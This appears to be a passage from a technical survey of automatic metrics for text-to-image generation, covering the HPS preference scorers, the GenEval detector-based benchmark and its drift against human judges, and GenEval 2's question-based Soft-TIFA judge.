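The three rows with VQGAN+CLIP are more worrying, because there the score agrees with annotators less often than they agree with each other. Averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts a picture over hundreds of iterations until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt, and v2 is a tuned CLIP, so it may still make some of the same errors as the original. This explanation is incomplete, because FuseDream also optimises its pictures against CLIP, yet v2 does well in most other comparisons involving FuseDream.

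Score differences are very small near the top of a ranking. On the v2 benchmark's animation prompts, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 leads Realistic Vision by 28.24 to 28.22, while the averages of the ten prompt groups vary by about 0.14 for each model. In the HPSv3 comparison, three newer generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev, received identical v2 scores. Version 3 puts FLUX.1-dev ahead at 10.43, but Playground v2.5 and Infinity are still nearly tied at 10.27 and 10.26. A tie is not a defect if people are also split, but it means the score can't be used to choose between the models.

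The published accuracy of v2, 83.3% on the HPD v2 test set, is somewhat too high because Wu and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest accuracy on that same set. An unbiased estimate would need pairs that weren't used to choose the settings. The inflation is probably small, since most of the learning rates they list give between 82.9% and 83.3%.

Version 3 applies a 95% confidence filter to its newly annotated training pairs. This gives clean labels but removes many of the close calls on which competing models differ. Version 3's accuracy may therefore be less informative about contested pairs than about clear ones.

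### A higher guidance scale raises the score

Raising the guidance scale past some point makes images garish, but the preference score can keep rising. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), Stable Diffusion XL gets a v2 score for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" of 31.45 at a scale of 5.5, 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. Image quality has started to degrade by 20, yet at a temperature of 0.01 the predicted preference for that image over the one at 5.5 is about 76%.

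This matters for research because many papers propose new ways to guide generation and use preference scores to show that they work. A new method may do something useful, or it may push harder towards the prompt under another name. *Guidance Matters* separates the two effects. At each denoising step, ordinary guidance moves only along the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. A new method's prediction splits into a part along the same direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

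method's prediction = prediction without prompt + ωₑ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt) + remainder

The average of ωₑ over the steps is the method's effective guidance scale. A fair comparison is therefore with ordinary guidance at that scale rather than at the default.

The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion XL on the 3,200 prompts of the v2 benchmark. A win means the method's picture has a higher v2 score than the picture from ordinary guidance.

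| Method | Effective scale | Wins against scale 5.5 (%) | Wins against equal scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91 | 72 |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83 | 66 |
| SAG | 7.4 | 80 | 64 |
| SEG | 6.1 | 70 | 66 |
| PAG | 6.0 | 68 | 65 |
| TDG | 8.3 | 67 | 47 |
| FreeU | 7.4 | 63 | 50 |
| APG | 13.3 | 18 | 19 |

The drop is small for SEG and PAG, whose effective scales are close to 5.5, and large for most of the others. TDG, which the paper built as a decoy, blanks out half of the prompt to make a weaker version, also steers away from that version, and takes its settings from a search for the highest v2 win rate. It beats ordinary guidance on two prompts in three by the usual standard, but loses slightly more often than it wins at an equal scale.

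Five of the eight methods still win most comparisons at an equal guidance scale, so guidance doesn't fully explain their wins. But the win rates come from the scorer, with no human votes, and they depend on the choice of scorer. Averaged over v2 and four other scorers, only Z-Sampling's win rate stays clearly above half, at 62%.

Some rise in HPS with guidance is reasonable, because compliance improves too. In the same paper, the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion XL goes from 55.8% at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 58.5% at 7.6. But in a further experiment that changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs from COCO, the v2 score rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them. People tend to like vivid colours, so this may reflect human taste, but it has nothing to do with whether the picture shows what the prompt asks for.

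APG is designed to remove the over-saturation that strong guidance causes, but it wins only 18% of its comparisons on v2. People might dislike its images too, and without human votes there is no way to tell. A team that relied on v2 would have dropped the method, perhaps wrongly.

Version 3 reduces this problem but does not remove it. On 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, equalising the guidance scale lowers the eight methods' win rates by about 6 points on average with v3, compared with about 11 with v2. Z-Sampling falls from 79% to 67% and TDG from 59% to 49%. The v3 score of ordinary guidance also rises from 6.84 at the default scale to between 7.20 and 7.66 at the higher scales.

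### Detail that the prompt does not mention

The score can also fall for a bad reason. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP mark down pictures for containing more than the prompt states. They divide the information in a picture into the part it shares with the text, I(v;t), and the extra part, I(v|t), which covers texture, atmosphere and unrequested background. They then approximate the cosine as

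cosine ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) × [I(v;t) + I(v|t)] )

where I(t) is the information in the text. Suppose the text holds one unit and the picture expresses all of it. With three further units of detail, the formula gives 1/√4, or 0.5. With eight further units it gives 1/√9, or 0.33, though the picture complies exactly as well as before. The formula is a heuristic for how CLIP behaves, and Ba and colleagues don't derive it from CLIP's training.

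To test the idea, they had language models expand 800 short prompts with compatible detail, then generated pictures from both sets of prompts with six models. Plain CLIP's cosine was 0.007 to 0.029 lower for the richer pictures. HPS v2 also fell for all six models, but only by 0.001 to 0.003. On the usual scale that is 0.1 to 0.3 points, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to between 52% and 57%. Preference training therefore seems to have removed most of the bias, but not all of it.

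A second test had the opposite result. Ba and colleagues paired detailed pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 with pictures that Pick-a-Pic users had chosen, and v2 gave the detailed picture the higher score 71.6% of the time, compared with 52.8% for plain CLIP. Neither figure measures agreement with people, because nobody voted on these pairs. Ba and colleagues simply labelled the more detailed picture as the better one. That assumption is reasonable for a fantasy landscape but wrong for a single green triangle, one of their test prompts, because unrequested extras can make a picture comply less with the prompt and should then lower its score.

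### What the network never receives

Version 2 shrinks images to 224 × 224 pixels and divides them into patches 14 pixels wide. A 1,024 × 1,024 image loses about 95% of its pixels, and each patch covers an area that was 64 pixels wide in the original. Details such as a misspelt shop sign or a sixth finger can disappear. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how resolution affects preferences.

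The text is also limited to 77 tokens, or perhaps 50 to 60 English words, and anything after that can't affect the score. One caption in the HPDv3 benchmark describes a peacock's plumage, its crest, a white marking beside its beak and then the eye patterns on its tail. The cut falls roughly where the description of the tail begins, so v2 would score a peacock with the wrong tail as if the caption had never mentioned the tail. This may be partly why v2 does so poorly on HPDv3.

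Version 3 relaxes v2's limits on image resolution and prompt length. Ma and colleagues trained it on images resized to 448 × 448 pixels, which is four times as many pixels as v2 receives but less than a fifth of those in a 1,024 × 1,024 image. Its vision-language model also accepts much longer prompts.

The training prompts also have gaps. When ChatGPT cleaned up the user prompts, it removed modifiers such as lighting, sharpness and artists' names. For example, a request for the goddess Isis as a renaissance oil painting became a sentence about a regal depiction of Isis, with no mention of paint. The clean-up made the prompts clearer and less contradictory, but it left v2 fewer examples for learning whether a picture follows a request about style or lighting. Wu and colleagues note that the data also omits logos and graphic design. HPDv3 covers twelve categories, including design and science,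 but Ma and colleagues caution that it still has few examples of specialised subjects such as medical imagery.

### Whose preference it is

Fifty of the 57 people who labelled HPD v2 were under 35, and none had special training in art. HPDv3 used a larger pool, but 89% of its annotators were aged between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage, because such a group captures the "preferences of fashion-conscious consumers", but in their list of limitations they warn of bias from the lack of demographic controls. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) treats it as inevitable that preference scorers absorb their annotators' cultural tastes.

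Averaging preferences would be a problem even with a perfectly representative pool. Suppose 60% of people prefer warm colours and 40% prefer muted ones. An accurate score ranks the warm picture higher, so a generator that makes only warm pictures gets the best average, even though 40% of people would choose the muted picture every time. Wu and colleagues defend the average as a guide to people's general tendency. That is reasonable for choosing a default style, but the average is less helpful to a user who has asked for something else.

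Guo and colleagues argue that v3 makes this worse because its annotator entry test and confidence filter screen out disagreement, where unconventional tastes would show up. The criticism is sound for the newly annotated data, but they overstate it when they say that only high-confidence pairs went into training. About 620,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney and did not go through that filter. Many of these pairs record a single user's choice.

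Those pairs do carry disagreement into the training of v3, but the reported score, which is only the mean, doesn't show it.

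## How GenEval checks an image against its prompt

Ghosh and colleagues kept taste out of GenEval altogether. A program checks each image against its prompt and marks it correct or incorrect.

### Six tasks and 553 prompts

Every prompt starts with "a photo of" and fills a fixed template with randomly chosen words. There are six templates, one for each task.

| Task | Prompts | Example | What the image must show |
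|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | the object |
| Two object | 99 | a photo of a bench and a dog | both objects |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three dogs | exactly that number |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a blue dog | the object in that colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a bench left of a dog | both objects, placed that way |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red bench and a blue dog | both objects, each in its own colour |

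Attribute binding means giving each property to the right object. Many later papers call this task colour attribution.

The object names are the 80 classes of COCO, the photograph collection that also supplied captions for HPS v2. Ghosh and colleagues chose them because most good object detectors are trained on it. Counts run from two to four, and positions are above, below, left and right. The ten colours are red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, brown, black and white.

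Because the choice is random, some prompts are implausible, such as one that asks for an orange giraffe and a white baseball glove. This makes it hard for a model to succeed by reproducing pictures it has seen. As a baseline, Ghosh and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for the closest matches to each prompt. The retrieved images were correct 89% of the time for single objects and never for attribute binding.

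### Objects, positions and colours

The program first runs Mask2Former, a neural network trained on COCO to detect objects. For each object in the image, the network outputs a class name, a confidence between 0 and 1, a bounding box (an upright rectangle around the object) and a mask that marks the object's pixels. The program keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3.

That threshold works badly for counting, because a picture with several objects of the same kind produces many spurious boxes. Ghosh and colleagues therefore raised it to 0.9 for the counting task only. They measured the effect with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

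κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The higher threshold raised kappa between GenEval and human annotators from 0.37 to 0.65 on the counting task.

Only the counting task limits how many objects may appear, so an image with three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop".

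For position, the program compares the centres of the two bounding boxes. Earlier metrics counted any difference between the centres, but people don't see two heavily overlapping objects as being to the left or right of each other. GenEval therefore requires a minimum distance that grows with the size of the objects. Object A is left of object B if

x_A < x_B − 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

where x is the horizontal position of a box's centre and w is its width. The other three directions follow the same pattern, with heights in place of widths for above and below. Ghosh and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 because it gave the best agreement with people.

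To check colour, the program crops the image to the object's bounding box and paints everything outside the object's mask grey. It then uses CLIP to compare the crop with three phrasings of each of ten colours, such as "a photo of a blue dog" and "a photo of a blue object", and picks the colour with the highest cosine similarity. The ten colours exclude grey, partly because the program uses it for the background and partly because grey objects often look almost black or white. The program must choose one of the ten, so it can't label a turquoise dog as between blue and green.

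Cropping and masking matter most for attribute binding. When CLIP received the whole image, its agreement with human annotators on that task, measured by kappa, was 0.01, about the level of chance. Cropping raised kappa to 0.33, and cropping with masking raised it to 0.49, compared with 0.65 between two annotators. GenEval can use CLIP even though it is poor at binding colours to objects, because GenEval gives it one object at a time.

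### One image through the pipeline

None of GenEval's 553 prompts combines colour with position, but the same checks can still be applied, one after another, to a prompt that does, such as "a red bench to the left of a blue dog".

Suppose the plain snapshot from the earlier example is 1,024 pixels wide. The detector finds a bench with confidence 0.93 and a dog with confidence 0.97, so both objects are present. The bench's box is 400 pixels wide with its centre 300 pixels from the left edge, and the dog's box is 240 pixels wide with its centre at 740. The bench's centre is 440 pixels left of the dog's, which exceeds the minimum distance of 0.1 × (400 + 240), or 64 pixels, so the position is correct. The crop of the bench is most similar to "red" and the crop of the dog to "blue". The image passes every check and scores 1.

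Suppose another model draws the same scene with the colours swapped, a blue bench to the left of a red dog. Both objects are present and in the correct position, but the colour check returns "blue" for the bench and "red" for the dog, so the image scores 0. It would also score 0 if only the dog had the wrong colour, or if it showed an empty street.

In GenEval itself, the picture with the colours swapped would fail the attribute-binding prompt about a red bench and a blue dog. It would pass the position prompt about a bench left of a dog, since that prompt doesn't mention colour. A model could do well on both tasks and still do poorly when a user asks for colour and position together.

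Ghosh and colleagues' code records a score and, for each failure, a reason such as a missing object or a wrong colour. Researchers can use these reasons to look for patterns. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 swaps colours much more often than IF-XL, a 2023 model from Stability AI's DeepFloyd lab. IF-XL tends to put the first object named in the prompt on the left, even when it should be on the right.

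### From correct images to a score

Evaluators usually generate four images for each prompt, or 2,212 in total. Ghosh and colleagues chose four because services such as Midjourney showed users four images at a time. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) still uses the official detector and four images per prompt for its final evaluation, but generates only one per prompt to track progress during training.

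The program calculates the share of correct images in each task, then averages the six shares:

GenEval score = (single object + two object + counting + colours + position + attribute binding) / 6

The average over tasks differs slightly from the share of all images that are correct, because the tasks have different numbers of prompts. IF-XL averages 61.0% over tasks, but its task scores imply that about 59.3% of its images are correct. A difference of that size matters because new models often claim gains of only two or three points, as Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenEval 2*. Ghosh and colleagues found that overall scores varied by one or two points with the random seed.

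The all-or-nothing rule makes prompts with several requirements much harder to pass. An attribute-binding image needs two objects and two colours. If a model got each of these four things right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 66% of its images would pass. The rule suits users who need the whole prompt followed, but an image that gets most of the prompt right scores the same as one that gets none of it right.

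The average can also hide a weakness. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports an overall score of 85% for its model, with 100% for single objects, 98% for two objects and only 53% for counting. For prompts that ask for a specific number of objects, such as three dogs, the counting score is more useful than the average.

### How well it agreed with people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues tested GenEval on 1,200 images. For each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, they took four images each from Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and the LAION-5B search. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers annotated each image, which gave 6,000 annotations for about $3,600. The workers listed the objects they could recognise, answered questions about number, colour, realism and position, and rated how well the image fitted its caption.

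The table shows how often GenEval and CLIPScore agreed with the annotators, and how often two annotators agreed with each other, in percent.

| Task | GenEval | CLIPScore | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Two object | 79.9 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 82.3 | 73.4 | 90.1 |
| Colours | 80.8 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| Position | 82.3 | 68.2 | 79.7 |
| Attribute binding | 79.9 | 73.2 | 85.3 |
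| All tasks | 83.4 | 79.8 | 87.8 |

On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval's agreement rose to 91% and CLIPScore's to 87%.

GenEval's overall lead over CLIPScore is less than four points. All of it comes from counting, position and attribute binding, and CLIPScore is slightly ahead on the other three tasks. (The text of *GENEVAL* gives a 22-point lead on counting, but that matches the results for an older CLIP model. The lead over the best CLIP model is nine points.)

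The comparison favors CLIPScore. CLIPScore produces a number rather than a pass or fail, so Ghosh and colleagues chose the cutoff for each task that agreed best with the annotators. They also tuned GenEval's counting and position thresholds on human annotations, but agreement stayed at about 82% on annotations held back from the tuning.

The high agreement on single objects is weak evidence of GenEval's accuracy. Almost all of those images were correct, so a program that passed every image would have agreed with the annotators almost every time. GenEval's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0 on that task.

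GenEval was also stricter than people from the start. Annotators judged 57% of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images and 72% of the IF-XL images correct, while GenEval scored the two models at 50% and 61%. The comparison is rough because the annotators judged images for only 100 of the prompts, but the gap suggests that GenEval rejected correct images more often than it accepted wrong ones. Kamath and colleagues later found larger gaps for some newer models.

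### The first results, and what has happened since

The top five rows of this table are from Ghosh and colleagues' original results. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) collected the DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 scores for comparison in *ReNO*, and the last two rows come from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Single object | Two object | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
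|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | 73 | 11 | 12 | 37 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97 | 38 | 35 | 76 | 4 | 6 | 43 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98 | 51 | 44 | 85 | 7 | 17 | 50 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 98 | 74 | 39 | 85 | 15 | 23 | 55 |
| IF-XL | 97 | 74 | 66 | 81 | 13 | 35 | 61 |
| DALL·E 3 | 96 | 87 | 47 | 83 | 43 | 45 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (8B) | 98 | 84 | 66 | 74 | 40 | 43 | 68 |
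| GPT-Image-1 | 99 | 92 | 85 | 92 | 75 | 61 | 84 |
| Qwen-Image | 99 | 92 | 89 | 88 | 76 | 77 | 87 |

In 2023, the best scores were 61% overall, 15% on position and 35% on attribute binding. Single objects were already easy for every model except minDALL-E, so that task has been of little use for comparing models since then.

Ghosh and colleagues used the separate task scores to see what improved a model. Larger versions of IF did better on two objects, counting and attribute binding, but not consistently on position. Further training raised Stable Diffusion's score from 41% in version 1.1 to only 43% in version 1.5. Version 2.0, which has a different text encoder (the network that turns the prompt into numbers), scored 51%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the text encoder may explain this increase, though the versions also differ in other ways.

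Most later gains came from position and attribute binding. By September 2026, *OmniHarness* (2026) reported an overall GenEval score of 99.7%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

### What the prompts leave out

Even a perfect GenEval score reflects only a narrow set of skills. GenEval gives no credit for beauty or style, so a plain snapshot of the bench and the dog gets the same score as a beautiful painting of the same scene, provided the detector recognises the objects in both. Eyring and colleagues used GenEval to measure faithfulness to the prompt, and a separate collection of longer prompts, Parti-Prompts, to test artistic ability.

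GenEval's prompts don't include actions (a dog jumping over a bench), written text in the image (a shop sign), materials, moods, lighting or depth relations such as "behind". Each prompt has at most two kinds of object and at most four of any one kind. Paragraph-long captions, like some in HPDv3, are far outside what the benchmark tests.

GenEval can also check only for objects in its detector's vocabulary, the COCO classes, which include "dog" but not "castle" or "lighthouse". Ghosh and colleagues note that it can count people but not their fingers. An image of a person with seven fingers on one hand therefore passes the prompt "a photo of a person" if the detector recognises the person.

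Because of these omissions, the benchmark takes little compute to run and its failures are easy to explain. They also mean that a high GenEval score is evidence that a model follows short, literal prompts about common objects, and only indirect evidence about anything else.

### Where the checks go wrong

Even within this narrow range, GenEval makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues identified three common causes:

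- **Objects with holes.** The mask can include background that shows through an object. A red bench on a lawn may have grass visible between its slats, which could lead CLIP to choose green.
- **Overlapping objects.** The detector may draw one box around two dogs that overlap, so a correct picture of three dogs fails the count.
- **Clip art and simple drawings.** The detector learned mainly from photographs and is less reliable on other styles. A model that tends to draw cartoons may lose marks even when it follows the prompt.

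The position rule can also reject correct images. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table, which would probably fail because the two boxes overlap so much. The table's box reaches down to its feet, so the suitcase sits inside it. If the bottoms of the two boxes are level, the published rule accepts the suitcase as below the table only if its box is less than two-thirds as tall as the table's, so a small bag passes but a large suitcase fails.

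*EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for correcting images during generation, includes an audit of such errors. GenEval rejected 227 of the method's images, but the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct. GenEval's reasons for rejection included a missing backpack, a pink apple where the prompt asked for red, and two apples where it asked for three. If GPT-5.5 was right about all 190, the method's overall score would rise from 90.0% to about 98.4%.

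The audit checked only rejected images, so it can't show how often GenEval accepts a wrong one. The images had also already gone through the method's own checks and attempted corrections, which probably left fewer real failures for GenEval to find. With an ordinary model, a larger share of the rejections may be correct. Even so, *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cautions that a score below 95% doesn't necessarily mean a model's compliance falls short by the same amount.

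## How GenEval lost its agreement with human judges, and what GenEval 2 changes

In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's scores with human judgments on images from models that got roughly half to two thirds of the prompts right. GenEval still uses the same detector and CLIP model, but the images it scores have changed since then.

Benchmark drift is the loss of agreement between a fixed automatic judge and people as the images change. Kamath and colleagues use the term for what they found when they repeated GenEval's comparison with human judges in 2025. Drift is distinct from saturation, where the best models get nearly every prompt right and even a perfect judge could not tell them apart, and from training on the test, where a score rises because developers trained the model on the benchmark's prompts or its automatic check. In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow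 Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call GenEval "in-domain and close to saturated" for a model they trained on its prompts, and give their main results on other benchmarks. A new judge can repair drift, but saturation requires harder prompts, and training on the test requires prompts the model has not seen.

### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues chose eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model made one image for each of the 553 prompts, and six also made a second set from longer, rewritten prompts. Three annotators judged each image, and the majority decided the result for that image. This gave 23,226 judgements in total. All three annotators agreed on 85% of the images.

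The annotators answered two questions, whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. Only the first answer counted towards the result. The second question helped annotators keep the two judgments separate, so a picture of two dogs could pass even if one dog had two faces.

The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people marked correct.

| Model | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
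|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

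On the original prompts, GenEval's scores are within about three points of human judges' scores for the two oldest models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the newest, GenEval's score is 17.7 points too low, an error far larger than the gains that papers usually claim.

The error varies enough between models to change their ranking. Bagel scores 3.4 points higher than Gemini on GenEval but 5.4 points lower when people judge the images. A team that chose between them by GenEval score would have picked the model that follows prompts less well.

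The start of this trend is less certain than its end, because the early agreement may not have been as close as the first two rows of the table imply. In the 2023 study, GenEval scored IF-XL, the best model of that year, about 11 points lower than people did, a gap about as large as the current one for Qwen-Image. That comparison was rough and used different annotators and questions, so it isn't conclusive.

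GenEval scores published since the audit look similar. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), Google's Nano Banana Pro scores 83%, below Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev at 87%, and only three points above Janus-Pro, a much older model with 7 billion parameters. The audit gives reason to doubt this ranking.

*UniEvo-VL* gives a more direct sign. Qwen-Image-2512, a later release of Qwen-Image, scores 74.7% with GenEval's detector, but a Gemini model that checked the requirements one by one found 95.3% of them met. The figures measure different things, because GenEval fails an image for a single missing requirement. But even with three requirements per prompt and independent errors, 95.3% would mean that about 87% of the images were fully correct, still above 74.7%.

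### Why the gap grows

The failures that Kamath and colleagues show come from the object detector, which was trained on COCO photographs. Dining tables in COCO are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, so a correct image failed. When prompted for a toothbrush above a bus, Bagel drew one, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this happened because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms and people's hands, while objects in its skies are often birds.

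The gap also has a simpler cause, which would apply even if the detector were no worse on new images than on old ones. Better models make more correct images, so GenEval has more images it can wrongly reject. Suppose it rejects 13% of correct images and accepts 14% of incorrect ones, whichever model made them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is right 42.5% of the time, so it would lose about 5.5 points to wrong rejections and gain about 8 from wrong acceptances, making its score 2.5 points too high. Qwen-Image is right 92.4% of the time, so it would lose 12 points and gain only 1, making its score 11 points too low.

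Both results match the audit, and the same two rates predict the gaps for Stable Diffusion XL, both Stable Diffusion 3 models and Bagel to within two points. The rates are guessed rather than measured, but their fit suggests that much of the growing gap was bound to appear as models improved. For FLUX.1-dev and Gemini, the rates predict gaps of about 6 and 11 points, but the actual gaps are 10 and 18, so something about these models' images seems to make the detector err more often.

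### Prompt rewriting, and a saturated test

Many newer systems use a language model to expand a short prompt into a detailed description before the image generator receives it. "A photo of two backpacks" becomes a paragraph about two backpacks side by side on a wooden floor, one black and one navy blue, with zips, straps and soft lighting. The judge still compares the image with the original prompt.

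Prompt rewriting can affect scores more than the choice of model does. When humans judge the images, rewriting raises FLUX.1-dev's score from 73.1% to 95.3%, moving it from last among the four newest models to second place, while Gemini gains 3.6 points. If one model is tested with rewriting and another without it, the difference in their scores could therefore come mostly from the prompts.

Readers can easily compare scores from original and rewritten prompts by accident. FLUX.1-dev has a GenEval score of 66% in *Mage-Flow* and 82% in *PixelUMM* (2026), and its position score rises from 22% to 68%. *PixelUMM* marks the higher figure with a dagger to show that it used rewritten prompts, but puts it in the same column as scores from the original ones. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dagger. A reader who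 misses it would credit FLUX.1-dev with 16 points that come from a language model's rewriting of the prompts.

With rewriting, people accept at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest models. The highest- and lowest-scoring of these models differ by about ten images out of 553, which could easily be chance. FLUX.1-dev came out in August 2024, so GenEval's prompts had been close to solved for over a year when the audit appeared.

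GenEval's own scores don't show this. They range from 79.6% to 87.2% for the same images, but much of the shortfall from 100% comes from correct images that the detector rejects, so there is less room for improvement than the scores suggest. OmniHarness scored 99.7% in September 2026, so its images must be easy for this particular detector to recognize as well as correct.

### GenEval 2: longer prompts and new objects

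Kamath and colleagues released a successor, GenEval 2, with the audit. It has 800 templated prompts and measures each prompt's difficulty by its number of "atoms". An atom is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation, and the words "a" and "and" don't count. There are 100 prompts for each number of atoms from three to ten. "Two metal toys" has three, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten.

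GenEval 2 also changes the vocabulary. Half of its 40 objects, such as flamingos, croissants and trumpets, come from outside COCO. The 18 attributes include materials (glass, stone) and patterns (striped, checkered) as well as colours. Counts go up to seven, the positions now include "in front of" and "behind", and there are three actions (chasing, playing with and jumping over), which apply only between animals. Unlike in GenEval, prompts can combine colour and position, as in the earlier example of the red bench and the blue dog, which would count as five elements.

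For each model, people checked every element in 400 images, and an image passed only if all its elements were correct. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the highest pass rate, 35.8%, although people marked 85.3% of the individual elements in its images correct. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini had the highest pass rate, 31.0%.

Gemini got 58% of the three-element prompts right and 4% of the ten-element ones. Its average accuracy per element was 84.4%, so if errors were independent, it would get about 60% right at three elements and 18% at ten. Long prompts contain more counts and positions, which probably explains the shortfall at ten elements. Gemini drew only about 70% of counts and positions correctly, compared with 99% of objects and 91% of attributes.

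### From TIFA and VQAScore to Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 also drops the object detector. In its place, a vision-language model answers questions about the image, an approach with two main forerunners.

In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, and the score is the share that the vision model answers as expected. The first release had about 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts. The mismatched answers show what went wrong in the image. However, the language model may leave out part of a long prompt, and each answer counts only as right or wrong.

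Lin et al., in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt:

VQAScore = probability of "Yes" to "Does this image show {prompt}?"

A probability can reflect uncertainty, unlike TIFA's right-or-wrong answers, but a single number doesn't show which part of the prompt the image failed to match.

Soft-TIFA, the method in GenEval 2, asks one question per element and keeps the probability of the right answer each time. The templates that produce the prompts also produce the questions, so no element goes unchecked. If the N elements of a prompt get probabilities p₁ to p_N, there are two scores:

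arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates what share of the elements are right. The geometric mean is the main score and is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right, because one very low probability greatly reduces the product. For both, the benchmark score is the plain average over all images.

Kamath and colleagues describe an image that FLUX.1-dev generated for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Both counts are wrong, and the vision model gives the correct answer for each count a probability below one in ten million. The other five elements each score 0.99. The arithmetic mean of the seven scores is 0.71, and the geometric mean is 0.01.

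The geometric mean is much more lenient when the vision model gives a faulty element a low score instead of zero. Suppose nine elements of a ten-element prompt get 0.95 and the last gets 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.87 and the geometric mean is still 0.76, although a person who noticed the fault would fail the image. In a three-element prompt, two elements at 0.95 and one at 0.1 give a geometric mean of 0.45. The same fault lowers the score less in a longer prompt, and a score of 45 on GenEval 2 doesn't mean that 45% of the images are fully correct.

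### How well the new judge agrees with people

Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with human judges using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 50%. When all three methods use the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the geometric mean reaches 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. The geometric mean's lead over VQAScore comes mostly from images made with rewritten prompts, where it is 3.9 points, compared with 0.7 points on the original prompts.

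AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge can have a high AUROC even if its scores are too high or too low overall. Soft-TIFA has a high AUROC, but it scores all eight models higher than people do. Its headline score for Gemini is 44.6, while people accept 31.0% of the images. For Qwen-Image, the figures are 33.8 and 26.8, so Gemini's lead grows from 4.2 points under human judgment to 10.8 under Soft-TIFA. GenEval scored the best model too low and GenEval 2 scores it too high, but both have their largest errors at the top of the table, where researchers most want to compare models.

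The ranking agrees with human judges better than it did with GenEval. The only difference is that FLUX.1-dev falls just behind two Stable Diffusion models that people score about a point below it, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 400 images per model. The arithmetic mean is also close to the human count for the newer models. For Gemini, the mean is 82.8 and the human count is 84.4.

The vision model has difficulty judging actions. Across the four newest text-to-image models, people accept an average of 65.0% of the actions, but the vision model gives them an average score of only 31.4. *NegT2IBench* (2026) points to a similar difficulty with relations in its own prompts. When automated judges answer one question about the whole prompt, their rank correlations with people are 65 to 78 out of 100 for colour, but only 25 to 53 for four kinds of relation. Asking a separate question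 about each element recovers part of the drop. Each category has only 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

An outside test moderately favours the GenEval 2 judge. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared many automatic judges with existing collections of human ratings. On images made for GenEval, the GenEval 2 judge has a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for VQAScore, 0.48 for GenEval's own detector and 0.32 for HPS v2. The low figure for HPS v2 is expected, because its score mixes prompt compliance with looks. Five other collections have results for both the GenEval 2 judge and VQAScore. The GenEval 2 judge correlates better with human ratings on three of them, and worse on the TIFA collection (0.68 against 0.70) and on GenAI-Bench (0.48 against 0.55), which Lin et al. introduced together with VQAScore.

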